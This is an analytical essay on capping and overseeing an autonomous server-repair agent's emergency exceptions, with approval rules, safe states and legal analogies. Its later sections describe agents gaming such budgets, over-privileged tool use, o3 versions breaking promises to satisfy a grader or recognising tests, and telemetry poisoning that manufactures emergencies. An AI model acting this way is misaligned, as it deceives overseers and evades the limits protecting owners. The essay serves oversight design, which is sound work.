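A recurring need does not always call for a larger budget, even when every use was genuine. If the agent keeps invoking the exception to restart seven servers instead of five, the owner should consider raising the normal limit to eight restarts an hour. Those cases would then no longer need the exception, and she could lower the emergency budget to match. If the same faulty program keeps freezing servers, she should repair it.

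Google has a comparable rule for its service failure budgets. Its *Example Error Budget Policy* requires a team to plan top-priority work on any class of outage that uses more than 20% of the budget in a quarter. The service agent has 18 invocations a quarter, so four uses for the same kind of fault would exceed that threshold. Google Cloud describes an outage that used 70% of a 30-day budget by itself. It needed no further escalation if engineers judged that kind of failure rare or adequately mitigated, but a recurring failure would be treated differently.

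An exceptional month shouldn't permanently raise the budget. In Mohammadi's design, when a person approves exposure beyond the budget, the system records it in a separate allocation and leaves the ordinary budget unchanged. The owner can then see how much extra risk she accepted.

A quarterly review would give her slightly firmer evidence than a monthly one. If genuine emergencies still average two per 30 days, she will see 12 or more in 90 days about 2% of the time if they are independent, and about 11% of the time if they cluster as in the geometric example. Seeing 12 in a quarter would therefore be a good reason to look for a common cause, but weak evidence that the underlying rate has risen.

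She should also revisit the budget whenever she changes the agent's model, because a budget based on the old model's log may not suit the new one. Chen gave three models the same tasks under the same rules and found that they proposed different numbers of further actions after a refusal, and so needed different amounts of reserve.

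## What should happen when the budget is empty?

With a cap of five invocations in 30 days, the service agent will sometimes face a sixth emergency. If severity is unrelated to order, the sixth has a one-in-six chance of being the worst, and the chance is higher when the emergencies share a cause that is getting worse. The main objection to a hard cap is that the agent uses its budget on the earliest emergencies and may have no invocations left for the most serious one.

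How much this costs depends on what the agent may still do. Suppose forty servers freeze at 3 a.m., the budget is empty and nobody responds until eight. If the system switches the agent off, the service loses 40 × 5 = 200 server-hours. If the agent returns to its normal limits, it restarts five servers immediately and five more each hour, and an engineer restarts the last fifteen at eight. The loss is then:

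5 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) + 15 × 5 = 125 server-hours

At $1,600 per server-hour, a refusal costs $200,000, the figure used earlier, and switching the agent off costs $320,000. If an engineer approves the exception after 15 minutes, the loss is about nine server-hours, or $14,000.

| Response | What it needs | If nobody answers | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, but keep the normal limits | A counter the agent can't alter | $200,000 lost by morning | The normal limits allow no useful action |
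| Retreat to a safe state | A state chosen in advance and permission to reach it | Reduced service until morning | Every available state does harm |
| Ask a person for a top-up | Someone awake who can judge the request | The same loss as a refusal | Approval becomes automatic |
| Allow at a higher price | A limit on how much the agent may owe | A longer wait for the next exception | The agent gives no weight to later emergencies |
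| Allow and call for immediate review | Someone who can end the exception early | Up to $20,000 lost if the diagnosis is wrong | The agent repeats the mistake before anyone looks |
| Keep a reserve for the gravest emergencies | A measure of severity the agent can't influence | No loss if the emergency qualifies | Someone can make a minor fault look grave |

### Why stopping may not be safe

Switching the agent off can do harm if it is halfway through a repair, though this default is tempting because it requires no judgement. For example, before restarting twenty servers, the agent might move their customers to a second data centre. If its extra permission ends at that point, the servers stand idle and the second data centre stays overloaded until a person intervenes. Parkinson and colleagues' proposed scheme carries this risk because the issuer withdraws every extra permission when the budget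 reaches zero.

Before the invocation begins, the owner can reserve enough of the budget for the agent to stop in an orderly way. The agent could then still take a few fixed steps, such as moving customers back to working servers, after the rest of the budget runs out. The owner should write the list of steps herself, since a general permission to "finish the job" could cover almost anything.

The same problem arises in nuclear regulation. A plant that temporarily breaches a licence condition may have to reduce power or shut down to comply, with no corresponding benefit to health or safety. Under its guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can choose not to enforce the condition in such cases.

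The safe state can also differ by action. Chen tests a design that gives each class of action its own default when the budget is too low. For example, a request to modify data becomes a dry run that shows what would change. A second version instead asks a person about destructive actions, large payments and commitments to outsiders. The two versions often allow the same total amount of activity, so Chen reports defaults and requests to people separately. For the service agent, the equivalent of a dry run is to list the forty servers it would restart, with the evidence for each, so that an engineer can check the list and do the restarts.

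The agent should also keep its ability to read logs and look for the cause. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that run networks and IT systems. It finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for those that change configurations or act without a person in the loop.

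### Waiting for a person

An agent that requests a top-up needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. *SPOQ* (2026), a design for teams of coding agents, lists three options when a person doesn't answer in time: skip the step, abort, or proceed on a best-effort basis. If the agent could proceed with an emergency exception, no answer would count as approval. An agent that waits 15 minutes and then receives a 30-minute exception can repeat the cycle 32 times a day, compared with 48 times if there were no cap. The same network failure could also cause the emergency and stop the message from reaching the engineer. It is safer for the agent to stay within its normal limits and contact someone else.

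*SPOQ* also recommends a second reviewer. Suppose each engineer has an independent 80% chance of answering within 15 minutes. With one engineer, the expected loss from the 3 a.m. failure is about $51,000. If the system contacts a second engineer after 15 minutes, the expected loss falls to about $24,000. The benefit is smaller if the same outage cuts off both engineers.

Asking before the budget runs out is better still. *SPOQ* proposes a warning when an agent has used 80% of its budget, slower operation at 90% and a halt at 100%. The 90% step can't apply to a budget of only five invocations, but a warning after the fourth lets the owner review the earlier logs and consider a top-up during the day.

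*RATION* (2026), an access-control design for AI agents, includes a softer step that doesn't require a person. When an action would exceed a behavioural threshold, the system withholds it for one check and tells the agent to re-read the user's request. The agent can then drop the action or propose it again. This takes little effort and may help an agent that has drifted from its task. But an agent that has mistaken a database fault for frozen servers will probably reach the same conclusion twice, so repeating a request should not be enough to get an exception when the budget is empty.

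### Letting the agent exceed the cap

A simple comparison favours allowing the sixth invocation and calling for immediate review. Refusing a genuine emergency costs $200,000, while allowing an unjustified one costs at most $20,000. If g is the chance that the emergency is genuine, allowing it is better when:

g × 200,000 > (1 − g) × 20,000

This holds whenever g is above 1/11, or about 9%. The same argument would apply to the seventh and eighth requests, but a long run of requests is evidence of a loop or an attack. A loop that made 48 mistaken invocations in one day could cost $960,000, so the owner also has to limit the number of overruns. If she can tolerate a loss of only $100,000, she can allow four ordinary invocations and one overrun. The reviewer must also be able to end the exception, because an alert that nobody reads until eight in the morning has no effect overnight.

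Allowing exceptions on an empty budget but deducting more units for them has a similar effect to a hard cap. Suppose the agent's token bucket gains one unit every five days, an ordinary exception uses one unit, and an exception on an empty bucket uses two. After one exception on an empty bucket, the balance is minus two, and the agent must wait 15 days for its next ordinary exception. If the deduction doubles each time, a limit of minus six allows two such exceptions, using two and four units, so the limit works as a hard cap. Larger deductions also don't deter a hijacked agent or one whose task ends that night, and they leave fewer units for the next genuine emergency.

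A reserve addresses the original objection more directly. Suppose one emergency in ten is grave, and the owner reserves the fifth invocation for grave emergencies. The table gives the expected number of refusals in 1,000 periods of 30 days under the earlier models of independent and clustered emergencies.

| Emergencies | Fifth invocation | Grave ones refused | Ordinary ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
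| Independent | Open to all | 2.25 | 20.2 |
| Independent | Reserved | 0.29 | 67.6 |
| Clustered | Open to all | 26.3 | 237 |
| Clustered | Reserved | 6.6 | 356 |

If emergencies are independent, the reserve is worthwhile only when refusing an exception in a grave emergency does at least 24 times as much harm as refusing one in an ordinary emergency. If emergencies cluster, six times as much harm is enough. The monitoring system should be used to classify emergencies as grave, for example by checking whether more than half the servers have stopped responding.

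### Rules without a cap

US law gives pilots an emergency exception with no limit on the number of uses. Under 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), a pilot in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action may deviate from any of the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot must send a written report if the regulator asks for one. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's manual *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance must also notify the controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance.

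Nuclear plants gained a comparable exception in the 1980s. When the NRC proposed it in 1982, its rules never allowed plants to depart from their licences. The proposal cites the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks of pressurised emergency cooling water, to keep nitrogen out of the reactor core. Nobody had foreseen this need during licensing, and the plant's technical specifications prohibited isolating the tanks.

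The present rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x) in eCFR, allows a plant to depart from its licence when three conditions hold:

- the action is reasonable;
- public health and safety need it immediately;
- no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first, and a companion rule in eCFR requires the plant to notify the NRC within an hour. Under the 1982 proposal, departures were expected to be rare and carefully reviewed afterward, with penalties only for unreasonable actions. The NRC rejected a recommendation to require its staff's agreement beforehand, arguing that this requirement would shift responsibility for safety away from the plant, possibly to officials unqualified to judge.

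These rules are a serious argument against caps. The number of past emergencies is weak evidence of whether the present one is real, and a limit written in advance may prohibit the one action that would help. But the rules rely on people who can lose their licences, and a pilot is also aboard the aircraft. An owner can retrain an agent or withdraw its exception after a mistake, but she has no comparable reason to expect the threat of either to restrain it beforehand. A one-hour reporting deadline also suits people who make a few decisions an hour, whereas an agent could order thousands of restarts before its report was due.

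The nuclear rule also doesn't let a machine act alone. The newer reactor rules in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* still require a qualified person to approve a departure beforehand. Even for drones, eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives the human remote pilot the power to deviate.

The conditions on each departure do carry over, because software can enforce them before the agent acts. The system can limit an exception to the forty frozen servers, and refuse it if five restarts an hour would be enough. It can also notify the engineer as soon as the agent invokes the exception, rather than rely on the agent to report it. Later judgement still has a role, but it falls on the owner who set the limits.

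### Making each continuation harder

Some constitutions let legislatures extend an emergency but require larger majorities for later extensions. Under section 37 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996*, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of members, and later ones need 60%. Each vote must follow a public debate, and courts may rule on whether the declaration and its extensions are valid.

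In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposes a steeper version for terrorist attacks. The government could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and any later ones 80%. In a legislature of 100, 21 members could therefore end the emergency after six or seven months.

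Ackerman wants each vote to force politicians and the public to ask again whether the emergency powers are necessary. Requiring the same majority for every renewal may be too weak a check. Israel's parliament can renew an emergency every year by simple majority, and when Ackerman wrote, the country had been under one since its creation, though its security situation may explain this equally well. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to a single term of up to six months. About ninety held the office over three hundred years, and none exceeded the term. Ackerman thinks a single-term limit is unsuitable for modern governments, which would have to replace experienced leaders in a crisis.

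An owner can copy two features of these systems. The power ends unless somebody acts to continue it, and whoever holds the power does not decide whether to renew it. For example, she might require approval from the on-call engineer for the first extra exception for a fault, from two engineers for the second, and from the head of the service for the third. Like Ackerman's, these steps should apply to one continuing fault, so that an unrelated emergency starts again at the first step.

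But a legislature has many members and weeks to debate, while the owner may have only two engineers, who could both be asleep. Extra approvers also help only if they examine the request. In Anthropic's test, people approved about 86% of dangerous commands. If three such people decided independently, all three would approve about 64% of them. Real colleagues would probably influence one another, which would raise that figure.

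### Claude Code's fallback

Claude Code still returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users can't change these thresholds, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*. The session total resets only when it reaches twenty and returns control to the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

In unattended runs, Claude Code now refuses the blocked action and lets the agent keep working instead of ending the process, so a few false alarms don't cut short a long task. This is like the service agent returning to its normal limits.

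It also leaves the agent free to keep trying. This matters more with a checking model than with a budget, because each new attempt is another chance for the model to make a mistake. A counter at zero refuses every request until the budget refills. An owner who adopts Claude Code's approach for emergency exceptions should be more careful about the other half of the rule, in which a single approval lets the agent resume acting without asking.

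### Why top-ups need their own limit

If a person can always grant another invocation, the only cap is what that person will approve. Anthropic's testers approved 910 harmful requests and refused 143. Someone who approved harmful requests at the same rate would grant an average of 6.36 more before refusing one. At $20,000 each, those would add about $127,000 to the $100,000 the owner decided she could bear.

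People also tend to turn repeated approvals into permanent ones. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. Many of these users may have had good reasons, such as working in an isolated test environment, but an engineer woken for the fourth time in a week is also tempted to make an approval permanent.

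The owner can count top-ups as part of the total from the start. Suppose she uses the safer form of the exception, in which the agent restarts ten servers and then checks the result. Her engineers can review eight invocations in 30 days, so she gives the agent six and holds two back as top-ups. Even if the agent misuses all eight, the loss is at most $40,000. The agent would need a top-up in about one 30-day period in 220 if emergencies are independent, or one in 17 if they cluster. An engineer who receives so few requests is unlikely to start approving them out of habit. *Beyond Code Generation* similarly counts approvals and escalations against a limited budget of human attention.

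Each top-up should also be narrow. Parkinson and colleagues call a top-up "restricted credit", and Claude Code's rules for approval in conversation are a useful model for how to restrict it. Under those rules, a user who wants to clear a blocked action must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and by default the approval covers only that action. For the service agent, "restart these forty servers within the next 30 minutes" would be a valid approval, but "do what you need to" would be too broad.

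Whoever approves a top-up should understand why the normal limit exists. In 1982, NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky argued that only senior reactor operators should approve departures, because ordinary operators had no training in the reasons behind the technical specifications. But NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) lets more senior staff decide even if they hold no operator's licence. An engineer who knows what a mistaken restart destroys is a better choice to approve a top-up at 3 a.m. than a manager who doesn't.

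Under older NRC guidance, the agency agrees not to enforce a licence condition only for a specified time, and it still considers enforcement action over the root causes that made the request necessary. The owner can make repeated top-ups less attractive in a similar way, by attaching a repair task to each one and refusing another for the same fault until that task is done. After the last top-up, the engineer has to restart the servers herself, using the list the agent has prepared.

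## Would the agent game its own budget?

An agent can stay within every limit on its emergency exceptions and still defeat the purpose of those limits. For example, it might call an ordinary fault an emergency or use up its spare exceptions on the last day of the month. Each form of gaming occurs only when a rule rewards it.

| Form of gaming | Rule that rewards it |
|---|---|
| Calling an ordinary difficulty an emergency | The agent's own account decides whether the trigger has occurred |
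| Spending leftovers before they expire | Unused exceptions vanish on a fixed date |
| Hoarding exceptions during real emergencies | A used exception takes weeks to come back |
| Packing several repairs into one invocation | Every invocation has the same charge |
| Staying just under an alert threshold | The threshold is fixed and the agent knows it |
| Inflating use to win a larger budget | The owner sets the next budget from past use |

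An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by being so sparing that it leaves forty servers frozen with four exceptions unused. A rule that counts unused exceptions in the agent's favour rewards this.

None of this has to be deliberate. If a developer trained the agent to close incidents quickly, training may have reinforced whatever closed them fastest, including a tendency to see incidents as emergencies.

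### Why scarcity discourages exaggeration

If exceptions are unlimited and carry no penalty, an agent that gains anything from them has reason to claim an emergency every time. Under a budget, each claim leaves the agent one fewer exception for other incidents. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that this kind of trade-off can lead people to report their preferences almost truthfully, without payments.

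In Jackson and Sonnenschein's simplest example, two people choose between two options, and each has a weak or a strong preference. With only one decision, both have reason to claim a strong preference. With two decisions, if each person may claim a strong preference on only one, each does best to name the decision they care about more. In the general version, people face many separate decisions and must report each strength of preference as often as it normally occurs. The share of false reports shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened one of the paper's bounds, but its conclusion still holds.

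Jackson and Sonnenschein credit Townsend with an earlier case that is closer to an emergency budget. In Townsend's 1982 model, one person has an uncertain income and shares the risk with another whose income is steady. Limiting the number of bad periods the first person can claim brings the arrangement close to the best possible result.

### Thirty incidents and two exceptions

Suppose the service agent faces 30 incidents in 30 days, two of which are real emergencies. Using the exception would save the owner $200,000 in the worst incident and $150,000 in the next worst. In each of the other 28, it would save at most $500, which is less than the $1,000 of harm the owner expects from misuse. Suppose also that the agent's training makes it act as if closing any incident quickly were worth an extra $5,000.

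Without a budget, the agent gains from every exception, so it invokes all thirty. With a budget of two, it picks the two real emergencies, because it values them at $205,000 and $155,000 and every other incident at $5,500 or less. The extra $5,000 applies to every incident, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Exaggerating every incident tenfold wouldn't change the choice either.

*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) studies how to delegate many decisions to someone whose preferences are unknown. Rankings, quotas and budgets can give the best worst-case guarantee, because they lead every type of delegate to behave as if it shared the delegator's preferences. This is useful to an owner who can't tell what her agent's training has taught it to value, but the agent must at least agree with her about which cases deserve more.

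An agent could easily use its exceptions on the wrong incidents if its developer scored it on the number it closed. Suppose the exception raises the chance of closing a small disk fault from 50% to 95%, but the chance of closing a forty-server failure only from 10% to 40%. The agent gains more from the disk fault, so with a budget of two exceptions, it uses both on disk faults and has none left for the two forty-server failures. Without a budget, it would have used the exception on those failures too. A budget can make things worse when the agent ranks incidents wrongly.

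### When the budget doesn't match the need

The linking result also requires the budget to match the true number of emergencies, and thirty incidents are too few to make that likely. If each incident has an independent one-in-fifteen chance of being a genuine emergency, exactly two emergencies occur in only 28% of periods. A budget of two leaves an average of 0.52 genuine emergencies per period without an exception. An agent that always uses its full budget also uses an average of 0.52 exceptions per period on ordinary incidents. It therefore makes the wrong decision in only 3.5% of incidents, but it fails to use the exception in 26% of genuine emergencies.

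With 300 incidents and twenty exceptions, the share of emergencies refused falls to about 9%. But that budget would have to cover ten months, and the agent could use all twenty exceptions in one night.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculate the errors quotas can cause outside the ideal case. If a doctor must prescribe three medicines to 200 patients according to a quota, on average at most 10% of the patients get the wrong one. With many patients, a quota that underestimates the need for one medicine by one percentage point leads to wrong prescriptions for fewer than 2%. These figures look small because they are shares of all patients. If 6.7% of the service agent's incidents are emergencies and its budget allows exceptions for only 5.7%, the budget blocks exceptions in 15% of the emergencies.

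One mismatch can also cause several false reports, which Ball and Kattwinkel call a "cascade of lies". Suppose the owner lets the agent label one incident a month as grave and one as serious. If two grave incidents and one serious incident occur, the agent has to report one of the grave incidents as serious, which forces it to report the serious one as ordinary.

A cap of six would avoid almost all the refusals, but it would also put less pressure on the agent to choose which incidents to claim. After two genuine emergencies, the agent could still claim four ordinary incidents as emergencies, so a generous budget would need other checks to catch those claims.

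### The last day of the month

The example also assumed that the agent could compare all thirty incidents at once. In practice they arrive one at a time, and the agent must compare each with those still to come. Suppose it has one exception left and incidents are equally likely to have any severity between 0 and 1. Let V(n) be the value of keeping the exception when n more incidents are still to come before the budget expires. The agent should use the exception on the next incident only if its severity exceeds V(n − 1), so:

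V(n) = [1 + V(n − 1)²] / 2, with V(0) = 0

With ten incidents still to come, V is 0.86, so the agent should use the exception only on an incident in the worst 14%. With one to come, V is 0.5. On the last incident, V is zero, so the agent should use the exception however minor the incident is. An agent that uses its budget sensibly from its own point of view will therefore hold back early in the month and use whatever is left at the end.

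US government agencies show this pattern with money. Liebman and Mahoney's *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017) reports that federal purchasing in the last week of the financial year was 4.9 times the weekly average in the rest of the year. Their 2013 working paper covers 14.6 million purchases and examines the quality of 686 large information technology projects. Projects that began in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower quality score. Agencies hold money back early in the year because they don't know what they will need, then spend what remains because they gain nothing by returning it.

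The comparison applies to an agent only if its training gives it something to gain from using an exception it doesn't need. An agent that placed no value on closing incidents faster could let its unused exceptions expire.

The natural remedy is to let unused money carry over. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, agencies that could carry money over would get the same value from 87% of the budget. A three-month carry-over period would bring almost three-quarters of the benefit. The Department of Justice may carry over its technology money, and its technology spending showed neither the year-end surge nor the fall in quality, although the evidence on quality covers few contracts. Carry-over fails if the legislature cuts the next budget by the amount saved. Similarly, an owner who reduces the agent's budget after every quiet month gives it a reason to use up whatever is left.

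*Discounted quotas* (Frankel, 2016) extends quotas to decisions that continue indefinitely. A discounted quota fixes the expected total number of uses but gives later uses less weight. If the weight falls by 1% with each day of delay, an agent that saves one exception for 30 days can then use 1/0.99³⁰, or about 1.35. The agent gains by waiting, and its savings never expire.

But one exception saved for 180 days would grow to about six, so the owner would need a ceiling to prevent a dangerous burst of exceptions. A ceiling brings back a weaker form of the incentive to use exceptions unnecessarily, as it does in a token bucket. When the bucket of three is full, an agent that uses one exception on a minor fault waits only five days for a replacement.

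According to Ball and Kattwinkel, Frankel's discounted quota is exactly optimal when there are payments, periods are independent and the agent's preferences don't depend on the situation. Emergencies that cluster violate the independence condition. In Guo and Horner's model of repeated allocation without payments, a discounted quota is not the best rule because needs persist from one period to the next.

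### Students with a risk budget

A small experiment suggests that a budget can make people override fewer warnings. In *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, Liu, Wang and Camp asked 40 undergraduates to find five screensavers on five different websites. A warning appeared whenever a student tried to open a site that a security company rated as dangerous. Twenty students saw only the warnings and overrode 81 of 104. The other twenty also had a budget of risk points, and each warning showed how many points the visit would use. They overrode 11 of 106.

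The students with a budget could earn $10 for finishing, plus up to $10 for unspent points, but they lost all their pay if they used up the budget. A dangerous visit cost 10 to 20 points, and saving 20 points was worth $2. Liu and colleagues introduced the budget, the displayed prices, the cash bonus and the penalty together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. Nobody ran out of points, so the experiment also gives little evidence of how people behave when their budget is nearly gone.

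The task also made caution easy. The students with a budget took only 15 seconds longer on average, about six minutes in total, because the web is full of safe screensavers. An agent with forty frozen servers may have no safe alternative that works in time.

Copying the cash bonus could make an agent too sparing. At the earlier costs, the owner wants an exception whenever the chance that the emergency is genuine, g, is above 9%, leaving aside the exception's value for later emergencies. Suppose training rewards each unspent exception as if it were worth $50,000. The agent then invokes the exception only if:

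g × 200,000 − (1 − g) × 20,000 > 50,000

This requires g to be above 32%. At a 30% chance, the agent would do nothing, although acting would save the owner $46,000 on average.

### How AI models use power and budgets

Experiments show more directly that some AI agents use more power than a task needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built a benchmark called ToolPrivBench from 544 simulated tasks. Each task offers three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete it. The standard tools sometimes return a temporary error unrelated to permissions. Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a more powerful tool before trying all the standard ones.

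Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was about 10% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and below 3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may not apply to the agent an owner would use now.

Agents were more likely to use needlessly powerful tools after other tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five tasks, but it used one in 13 tasks after one standard tool had failed and in 35 after two had. An agent that reacts this way could easily treat a run of ordinary errors as an emergency. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It cut one small model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

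Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models and labelled each tool with its level of power and a cost from 1 to 10. On Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from Alibaba, the labels cut premature use of powerful tools from 38.4% to 19.1%. Most of the improvement was only a delay. The agent tried each standard tool once, got a temporary error each time, and then used a powerful tool, although retrying a standard one would have worked.

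An instruction to prefer low-powered tools and retry them first worked better when combined with the label. Together they raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. On two smaller models, most of the effect remained after 30% of the costs were replaced with random numbers, so rough costs may be good enough to guide an agent's choices. But the costs in this test were not deducted from a budget, so the agents lost nothing by ignoring them.

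Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. It completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. The instruction alone raised its completion rate to 32.0%, but adding the cost labels lowered it to 23.3%. Stopping was a reasonable way to avoid excess power in these tasks, but during an outage, an agent that gives up after three temporary errors leaves customers waiting.

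Agents can also respond to a stated budget. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents a running count of how many searches and page visits they had left. With a limit of ten for each tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of difficult questions correctly, compared with 10.3% without the count. Agents without the count largely stopped benefiting from larger limits, while agents with it kept using them. The count came with advice for different budget levels and a request to "make the best use of the available resources". That wording suits a search budget, but an agent with an emergency budget should be told that leaving exceptions unused is normal.

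An agent that can see its budget may still be unable to plan around it. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models, at each step of recorded tasks, how much more budget they would need to finish. In all twenty combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated this amount more often than they overestimated it. When a task was going to fail, they still judged it feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. An agent that makes this mistake could use one exception after another on a repair that was never going to work. Poor forecasting may also make elaborate hoarding less likely, but only until forecasting improves.

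### Pleasing the reviewer

Developers often train agents by having an automatic grader score their work, and an agent may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing what its owner wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.

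Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing a coding task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Further training had made the model's behaviour depend more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

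The engineer who reviews the service agent's uses of the exception could play the same role as the grader. An agent like the late o3 version might describe minor faults as emergencies if it believed she rewarded fast repairs, or avoid the exception if it believed she disliked every use. This is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues did not test emergency budgets, and released models also receive safety training.

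These experiments show that some AI agents use too much power, give up too early or follow a grader's preferences. None of them gave an agent a limited number of emergency exceptions and tested whether it saved them for real emergencies, so they don't show how often a budget on exceptions would cause or prevent gaming.

### Remedies and their side effects

The owner can remove much of the reward for gaming by changing the rules, though each change has a drawback.

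| Problem | Remedy | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary difficulties called emergencies | The monitoring system decides whether the trigger has occurred | The agent can't respond to an emergency that the trigger doesn't cover |
| Leftovers spent before they expire | A few unused exceptions carry over | A larger burst becomes possible later |
| Hoarding | The owner refunds uses that a reviewer confirms | Confirmed uses no longer run down the budget |
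| Several repairs packed into one invocation | The charge grows with the number of servers | The agent may request too few and leave the repair unfinished |
| Use just below an alert threshold | A cumulative score with a secret threshold | The alarm reacts later to a runaway loop |
| Use inflated to win a larger budget | Only confirmed emergencies count towards the next budget | Reviews take longer, and their mistakes change the budget |
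| Too little use in real emergencies | A person reviews every trigger on which the agent did not act | The agent may learn to invoke the exception whenever it is in doubt |

The owner should also count together the emergency exceptions that all copies of an agent use, since the agent could otherwise get around its limit by spreading them across copies.

Another option is to train the agent to prefer standard tools. Yang and colleagues did this by rewarding models for trying them before a powerful one. One small model, Qwen3-8B, then used powerful tools unnecessarily in 27% of tasks, compared with 65% in the main test, and its scores on general tests barely changed. But trying ordinary repairs first takes time in an emergency. If the service agent restarts five of forty frozen servers and then waits 20 minutes before using the exception, the other 35 servers lose almost 12 server-hours. At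 $1,600 per server-hour, that is about $19,000, almost as much as the worst loss from a mistaken invocation. The owner should therefore set a short time limit for ordinary attempts.

She can use simulated outages to check whether the agent invokes the exception too rarely or too readily. The results may make the agent look better than it is. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that recognised a test and chose what they thought the evaluator wanted. Records of real incidents are harder to distort this way, provided the monitoring system keeps them and includes times when the agent could have used the exception but did not.

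## Could an adversary manufacture emergencies?

An outsider can exploit an agent's emergency exception without tampering with the agent or its budget, by causing or faking an incident that leads the agent to invoke the exception or use up the budget. Researchers have already deceived agents this way. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which crafted requests left misleading entries in a system's telemetry, the measurements and logs that show its condition. Agents that managed the system read those entries and compromised their own servers. Cleaning the telemetry before the agents read it blocked the attacks and did not hurt normal performance.

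Better evidence can expose an emergency that an adversary has faked in the data, but an adversary can also cause a real one. If someone overloads the online service until forty servers freeze, the service agent is right to restart them, but invoking the exception still uses up part of its budget.

### Four aims

An attacker's most direct aim is to make the agent use its extra power. Each time the agent mistakes forty healthy servers for frozen ones, it destroys orders worth $20,000. A cap works well against this because it limits the total loss. With a cap of six invocations in 30 days, the attacker can cause a loss of at most $120,000.

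An attacker may instead want to use up the budget before a real emergency, and then the cap works in the attacker's favour.

An adversary can also target the people who review the agent's actions. At six hours per review, four unrelated manufactured emergencies take up 24 of the 48 hours the engineer can spare in a month, and she may read the fifth log less carefully. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that any explanation shown to the owner come from trusted records, such as the task and the permissions requested, because an attacker who has hijacked the agent also controls any explanation the agent writes.

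The slowest attack is to inflate recorded demand so that the owner later raises the budget. If an attacker manufactured four emergencies every 30 days and reviewers accepted them all, the recorded rate would triple, and the earlier cost rule would set the cap at 13. The worst loss from misuse would then rise from $120,000 to $260,000. The elastic scheme has a similar weakness, because an audit proposes adding an extra permission to an agent's normal limits if the agent needs it in enough of its recent tasks. Parkinson and colleagues leave that decision to the owner, since frequent use does not show that permanent permission is safe.

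Before raising a budget, the owner should check where the demand came from. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for a single customer, access key or other source that accounts for a disproportionate share of recorded failures, such as 90% of those for one tool.

### Emptying the budget

Suppose a 30-day period starts with a full budget of six invocations, and an attacker manufactures four emergencies on the first day. That leaves two invocations. If genuine emergencies are independent, the agent needs more than two for them in about 32% of periods. The table compares attacks of different sizes and includes the expected loss, assuming each refusal in a genuine emergency costs $200,000.

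| Manufactured emergencies | Invocations left | Chance of running short | Expected loss from refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.45% | $1,200 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.3% | $15,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 32% | $108,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 86% | $400,000 |

The first two manufactured emergencies add about $14,000 to the expected loss, and the last two add about $292,000, so interrupting the attack partway is worthwhile. An alert on the third invocation in seven days would reach the engineer while the agent still had three invocations left.

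These figures assume that the attacker can't influence when genuine emergencies happen. An attacker who empties the budget to strike afterwards makes the next emergency certain, so the owner should treat an unexpectedly empty budget as a possible sign of an attack.

An attacker needs fewer manufactured emergencies to exhaust a token bucket than to exhaust the rolling cap, but more to keep it exhausted. Three will empty a bucket that holds three units. If the bucket gains one unit every five days, the attacker must manufacture another emergency each time, for a total of eight in 30 days. Under the rolling cap, six on the first day exhaust the budget for the full 30 days.

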